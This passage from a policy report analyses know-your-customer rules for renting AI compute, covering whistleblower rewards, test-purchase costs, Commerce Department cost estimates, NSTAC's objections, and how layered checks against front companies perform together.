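Employees can reveal that managers knew, which the other methods rarely can. If the allegations in the March 2026 server case are true, non-working replicas could fool an ordinary inspection, but the people who built and moved them could tell regulators about them.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their reports on export violations. For a $100 million fine, that is at least $10 million, enough to make up for a lost career. But the reward depends on what the government can collect, so if a reseller has only $5 million, the informant gets at most $1.5 million. This makes the incentive weakest at the small, short-lived resellers that are most useful to evaders. A fixed minimum reward, paid from a public fund, would correct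 this.

Rewards also attract poor tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which runs the best-known US whistleblower program, paid $255 million in awards in fiscal 2024. It received about 25,000 tips that year, more than half of them from two people. A whistleblower program for compute would be far smaller, but it would still need staff who could judge which tips were credible and which came from engineers with a grievance.

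### What a testing program would cost

There seem to be no public figures for the cost of one undercover purchase, but staff time gives a rough estimate. If an employee costs $200,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, each hour costs $100.

| Item | Marketplace test | Negotiated contract |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 10 hours, $1,000 | 400 hours, $40,000 |
| Company, website and documents | None | $10,000 |
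| Compute | 8 H100s for a day, $480 | 1,000 H100s for an hour, $2,500 |
| Total | About $1,500 | About $52,500 |

Thirty contract tests and 200 marketplace tests a year would cost about $1.9 million and require seven people. These estimates may be too low. GAO's 2009 investigation took 13 months, and its 2022 work on radioactive material took more than three years, including a ten-month suspension during the pandemic, though both involved more than test purchases.

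The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of $191 million and fewer than 600 employees in fiscal 2024, so the program would take about 1% of either. FinCEN had funding for 350 employees that year, according to Egan and Heim. Money is a smaller problem than finding seven people who can pass as AI developers and aren't already needed elsewhere. The bureau already lacks staff for its existing inspections. In a 2025 review of firearms exports, GAO found that the bureau had no dedicated personnel for checking on foreign buyers in the countries the review covered. It relied partly on Commerce Department colleagues whose main job is to promote American exports, and who might introduce a US company to a distributor and later have to inspect that distributor. A testing unit should be separate from anyone who helps providers win business.

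## Total cost and the dispute over whether hardening is worth it

The Commerce Department estimated that its January 2024 proposal would cost firms between about $0.3 million and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because the department didn't know how many firms sell or resell cloud computing. The low estimate covers 25 firms and the high one 1,837, including every telecommunications reseller in the country, although the department thought most of those resellers don't resell cloud services. The department also assumed more work per firm in the high estimate, costing each firm about $93,000 a year instead of $11,000.

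| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Checking new customers | $78,000 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the program | $97,000 | $72.8 million |
| Handling reports on resellers and AI training | $26,000 | $15.2 million |
| Certifying the program every year | $35,000 | $6.6 million |
| Reading the rule, writing the program and instructing resellers | $41,000 | $5.6 million |

The department assumed that each firm opens 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year and that a manager paid $118 an hour, including overhead, spends 20 minutes on each, or $39 per account. Twenty minutes is enough to look at a passport but not to trace a company's owners through three countries, so the estimate covers a check that a front company would usually pass. A bank's review of a corporate customer costs roughly $1,500 to $3,000. If each of the 1,837 firms reviewed 1,000 accounts that way, the first row's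 high estimate would rise from $71.5 million to between $2.8 billion and $5.5 billion.

This largely explains why outside experts gave much higher figures. In The Record's *Tech industry leaders and White House clash over plan for improved cloud*, experts warn that KYC could cost the industry billions of dollars.

The department lacked the data to put a value on the benefits, but a break-even calculation is still possible. The 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payments company, cost its parent company about $3 billion. At $171.7 million a year, the proposal would have paid for itself by preventing one such attack about every 17 years. That is a modest requirement, but nobody has shown that identity checks would have prevented any particular attack.

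Industry had no opportunity to dispute the cost of the November 2026 export rule before it took effect. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule without the usual notice and comment. Lost revenue may exceed the cost of paperwork. An overseas data center with 100 large customers would pay $300,000 a year to review them at $3,000 each, but losing one restricted customer with 1,000 H100s would cost it about $22 million in yearly revenue.

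### Why bank totals can mislead

Egan and Heim cite a survey that estimated the cost of financial-crime compliance in 2022 at $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which published the survey, sells compliance products. Its 2023 surveys estimated $61 billion for the United States and Canada together and $206.1 billion worldwide. Banks are unlikely to have cut their worldwide costs by a quarter in a year, so the drop probably reflects a change in method, and the totals are useful only as a rough indication of scale.

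Banks spend this much because they have to identify nearly every customer and then monitor enormous numbers of payments. A compute scheme with a high threshold would do neither. Suppose that ten providers serve 500 large customers, each of which rents from two providers. If each provider employs ten compliance staff at $200,000 and spends $900,000 on reviews, the ten together spend $29 million a year. A token office, a clearinghouse for warnings, a testing program and site visits would add roughly $20 million, going by the rough estimates for each:

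$29 million + $20 million = $49 million a year

That is about 0.1% of the US bank total. If each of the 500 customers rents 760 H100s all year, it is about 0.6% of what they pay for compute. The true figure could be several times higher without changing the comparison much.

The total that banks spend is a better guide to providers' costs if the law covers every account. Providers would then have to examine millions of small customers, handle false alarms and keep identity documents secure, much as banks do. They would still avoid some of the banks' costs because they don't process payments between strangers. But sign-up would be harder to manage, because people expect to get a cloud account within minutes.

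### The case against

The President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a group of company executives that advises the White House, made the best-known case against identity checks. In December 2022, the White House asked NSTAC how to stop foreign hackers from abusing American infrastructure. A working draft of NSTAC's *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023) concluded that requiring providers to verify foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse.

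The committee had reasons to reach that conclusion apart from the evidence. Amazon's security chief and Broadcom's chief executive chaired the subcommittee that did the study, and its members included staff from Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The White House had also asked for ideas that kept the system voluntary. But these companies know better than almost anyone how attackers behave on their servers, so their arguments are worth assessing on their merits.

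#### Capable states will get around the checks

NSTAC argued that the hackers who most worry investigators are the best able to pass as Americans. If they can't, they can use computers they have broken into. Kelly and Saade describe a network of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices that Chinese state hackers used to hide their traffic. There is therefore good evidence that hackers refused by one cloud provider have other options.

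This argument carries over only partly to AI. Hijacked cameras can relay an attack but can't train a leading model, so somebody who needs 3,000 H100s has to rent or buy them. The premise that states can pass an identity check does carry over, since experiments have shown how easily people can obtain anonymous companies. It is less certain that such a company could also get through weeks of contract negotiations.

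The committee also found that providers can't quickly tell foreign customers from domestic ones, so a rule aimed only at foreigners encourages evaders to pose as Americans. This is a strong objection to the 2024 proposal, but not to a scheme that checks every customer above a threshold.

#### Identity fraud will grow

The committee argued that if providers demand identification, attackers will buy stolen identities, and providers will hold more personal data for hackers to steal. Both claims are plausible, though the committee gave no figures for either. The size of both effects depends on how many accounts are checked. Americans already report more than a million cases of identity theft a year, so a few dozen evaders seeking large clusters would not visibly affect the market for stolen identities, but an identity check on every rented server might.

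#### Foreign clouds will gain

Witnesses told the committee that Chinese providers such as Alibaba and Huawei would benefit most, especially in emerging markets where customers worry less about Chinese data collection. One company said it had lost significant business in a country that imposed identity rules, because customers didn't want to hand over the information. Others feared that Europeans would see checks on foreigners as a new form of American surveillance, just after the United States and Europe had restored their agreement on data transfers.

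One company's experience is weak evidence, but customers can move an ordinary website from one cloud to another. They have much less choice with the most advanced chips, which Chinese clouds can't freely buy. The November rule also applies to American chips in other countries' data centers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or tighter chip licensing on countries that tolerate evasion. Those threats could keep customers from moving to such countries, but they also give foreign clouds a reason to switch to Chinese chips when those are good enough.

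Feldgoise and Dohmen, two CSET researchers, took a middle position in their comments on the 2024 proposal. They called customer identification an important step despite its limitations, but wanted the government to delay the rules on monitoring AI training until allies agreed to adopt similar ones.

#### Voluntary cooperation will suffer

The Record reported that the committee believed KYC would create obstacles to sharing threat information. The draft makes a narrower argument. It describes legal and reputational obstacles that already exist, such as the risk that a company that looks for and finds abuse will face claims from customers or regulators. It argues that KYC would reduce cooperation mainly because customers would move to foreign providers that don't help American investigators.

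There is little evidence that mandatory checks and voluntary sharing conflict. For US banks, legal uncertainty seems to be a bigger obstacle to sharing than the checks are. The committee wanted the government to agree on best practices with industry before imposing any identity rules. That order would be sensible if the practices had a deadline, but without one it could postpone the rules indefinitely.

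#### People will lose anonymity

The civil-liberties objection is that people shouldn't have to identify themselves to a company, and potentially to a government, to publish or compute. US law gives this some weight. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court held that Ohio couldn't ban anonymous campaign leaflets. Today's equivalent of a leaflet may well be a website on a rented server. One witness told the committee that people under authoritarian governments might avoid American clouds for fear that their own security services would obtain the records.

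Nobody seems to have measured how many people would stay away. The objection is strong against a rule with no threshold, such as the 2024 proposal. It barely applies to a customer that spends $1.4 million a month on chips, which is nearly always a company that has already identified itself to a bank.

#### How much of this the evidence supports

The committee acknowledged that it saw no rigorous studies comparing the possible approaches and could get no data to compare cloud providers with banks. A government witness admitted having no data on whether identity checks would be useful. The lack of data undermines the government's case, but it also means the committee was relying on judgment when it concluded that the checks would fail.

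The committee approved the report's recommendations unanimously, according to The Record. A senior Biden administration official replied that responsible companies in most industries know who their customers are, particularly when those customers could abuse their services. Mark Montgomery, who had directed a congressional commission on cybersecurity, wondered whether anyone in the industry thought cloud computing needed higher standards.

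Later critics mostly supported the aim but objected to the method. ITIF agreed with the goal but expected the measures to be ineffective. Kelly and Saade expected identity checks at sign-up to cost a lot without a matching reduction in risk. Early reactions to the November rule are similar in tone, though so far they come mainly from lawyers. Morrison Foerster expects major implications for a broad set of industries from parts of the rule that few had anticipated. It advises companies to review their customer checks and contracts promptly, and to consider commenting themselves or through trade associations. Law firms have an interest in telling clients that a rule is complicated, and the firm's alert is not evidence about whether the rule will stop evaders.

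### The case for

Supporters argue that the checks can be worthwhile without stopping everyone. Bryson Bort, the founder of a cybersecurity company, told The Record that KYC "adds a step" but doesn't solve the problem alone. The case for adding such steps assumes that they slow evaders down or make evasion more expensive, that the delay has some value, and that the steps place little burden on honest customers.

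The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. Disguising a training run slowed it considerably in small experiments, and splitting a job across providers wastes some computing. Renting 3,000 H100s for 90 days costs $16.2 million, so setting up eight front companies at $100,000 each would raise the total by only 5%. Lost time and the risk of exposure deter someone with that budget more than the extra expense does.

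The value of delay is harder to establish. When Egan and Heim wrote, the compute used to train leading models was doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, if an evader started level with the leaders and lost six months, the leaders would by then be using 1.4 to 2 times as much compute. That gap matters if a government mainly wants to stay ahead of a rival. If it fears a particular capability, such as help with a biological weapon, the delay helps only if somebody uses the time to prepare defenses. And as algorithms improve, a patient evader may eventually need too few chips to trigger a check.

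Egan and Heim expect the burden to be small because the scheme would affect only a few customers, and the providers able to serve them are large companies that can afford compliance staff. They also note that the customers already have most of the ownership documents because their banks ask for them, and that the provider doesn't have to look at anyone's data. These are good reasons at a high threshold, but growth in computing would bring more developers above it. If 30 customers were above a fixed threshold and the number doubled every year, there would be 960 after five years. The government could raise the threshold to limit the burden, but then it would stop checking developers whose models are as capable as those it once worried about.

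A screening scheme could also be useful even if it caught no evaders. Egan and Heim expect it to show the government which companies are working at the frontier and to help the government verify those companies' safety commitments. This benefit depends on honest customers, who are much easier to identify than evaders.

Much of the disagreement is about scope. Microsoft, for example, belonged to the committee that unanimously approved the 2023 report, yet Egan and Heim cite the company as a supporter of KYC. The two positions are consistent if Microsoft wanted checks on developers of powerful AI models but opposed checking every foreigner who rents a server.

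### How much several checks catch together

Suppose a provider, a bank and a licensing office each catch half of all evaders, and their mistakes are unrelated. An evader then passes all three checks only one time in eight:

share caught = 1 − 0.5^3 = 87.5%

At those odds, an evader needs eight attempts on average, which would take two years if each takes three months. The evader could save time by using eight front companies at once, which gives a 66% chance that at least one gets through. But on average seven of them would be caught, and each would leave investigators a director, an address or a bank account to follow up.

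The result is much worse if all three rely on the same company register, because one good front company then passes every check. Say that 40% of evaders have such a company. For each check still to catch half of all evaders, it has to catch five-sixths of the rest, so

share caught = 60% × (1 − (1/6)^3) ≈ 59.7%

A fourth check against the register would raise the share of evaders caught to just under 60%, and further register checks could not raise it above 60%. If a bank instead checked where the company's money came from, and independently caught half of evaders, the share would rise to about 80%. A check that uses a new source of information therefore helps far more than another check of the same source, even if both perform equally well when tested alone.

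Adding checks also means wrongly stopping more honest customers. If each of three checks wrongly stops 1% of them and the errors are unrelated, together they stop about 3%. Among 500 large customers, that is 15 companies instead of the five that a single check would stop. If each had 760 H100s sitting idle for a month while it proved it was legitimate, the idle chips would cost about $21 million, as much as the $49 million estimate includes for all the central offices. A provider can reduce the harm by treating a failed check as a reason to ask questions, but this also gives evaders more chances to explain themselves.

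### Measures that fail together

Several measures that look separate depend on the same evidence:

| Point of failure | Measures that rely on it | What defeats them together |
|---|---|---|
| Company registers | Sign-up checks, ownership links, repeated checks, authorization tokens | A front company with a convincing owner on paper |
| The provider's records | Usage totals, customer session records, token balances | A provider that leaves out some of its chips |
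| The chip's secret key | Attestation, signed replies to location checks | Someone who extracts the key |
| The paying account | Name matching, links between accounts with the same payer | A front company with its own bank account |

Front companies appear twice in the last column, so combining registers with payment rules is weaker than it looks. Chip keys fail for unrelated reasons, but checks on chips can't make up for a bad register. The measures most likely to work against a convincing front company rely on a bank that sees where its money comes from, an intelligence agency that knows its backers, or an employee who reports them.

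Some measures also achieve little until others are in place. Adding up usage across providers requires a common way to identify customers, and location checks require attestation. Penalties for failed test purchases require a legal duty to check customers. Reseller liability depends on audits or informants to detect violations, and tokens depend on audits of the providers' usage counts.

Audits support most of the other measures, so leaving them until last would be a mistake. But they can't correct a false entry in a company register.

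### Who pays

| Arrangement | Large clouds | Small providers | Customers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks for every account | Most of the total | The highest cost per dollar of sales | Everyone shows documents | Reviews programs |
| Full checks above a high threshold | Nearly all provider costs | Little, unless they rent out large blocks | Large ones answer questions | Sets the threshold and audits |
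| Government tokens | Checking tokens and reporting use | The same, for occasional large orders | Large ones apply and wait | Runs the office, perhaps with fees |
| Industry consortium | Most of the staff and software | Cheaper tools, but rules that larger firms may write | Risk several refusals at once | Little money, and little control |
| Liability for resale | Penalties that resellers can't pay, if the law passes them on | Staff, insurance and some closures | Higher prices, and refusals in risky regions | Investigators and courts |

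Providers may not bear these costs for long. When chips are scarce, they can pass most of a 0.6% increase on to customers without losing them, though they have to absorb more of it when chips are plentiful.

Governments pay little of the cost of screening under the banking model. The 2022 estimate of US compliance costs is roughly 180 times FinCEN's 2024 budget of $229 million, even after a $39 million annual increase. The real ratio is lower because other agencies also enforce these rules, but a regulator that pays so small a share has little financial reason to drop a check that doesn't work. Tokens partly reverse this, because the government needs more staff to vet more customers.

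#### Small providers and competition

Fixed costs burden small providers most. At the high end of the Commerce Department's assumptions, writing, updating and certifying a program costs a firm about $44,500 a year, however many customers it has. That is 2.2% of revenue for a marketplace that takes in $2 million a year, and a negligible share for Amazon.

The large clouds could pick up customers from small providers that closed, but their opposition in 2023 suggests they expected to lose more from the checks than they would gain. Slower sign-ups and any loss of foreign customers would probably cost them far more than the paperwork.

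The department decided against exempting small firms because attackers could use them instead. That is a good reason when a single cheap server is enough for an attack. For large training runs, the size of the order matters more than the size of the firm, so a threshold based on the number of chips would exempt most small providers without a separate rule for them. Small providers that rent out large blocks of chips would still need help. NSTAC found that small and medium-sized providers often lack even basic protection against fraud, partly because of the cost and partly because there is no agreement on which tools work. It wanted the government to look for ways to fund better practices among them.

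Small providers could also rely on another company's screening. The 2024 proposal would have let one provider adopt another's program, and Kelly and Saade suggest that a large cloud provider might run the checks for its resellers as a service. Either arrangement would save a small firm most of the fixed cost. But if 50 resellers used the same provider's checks, a front company that passed once could expect to pass at all 50.
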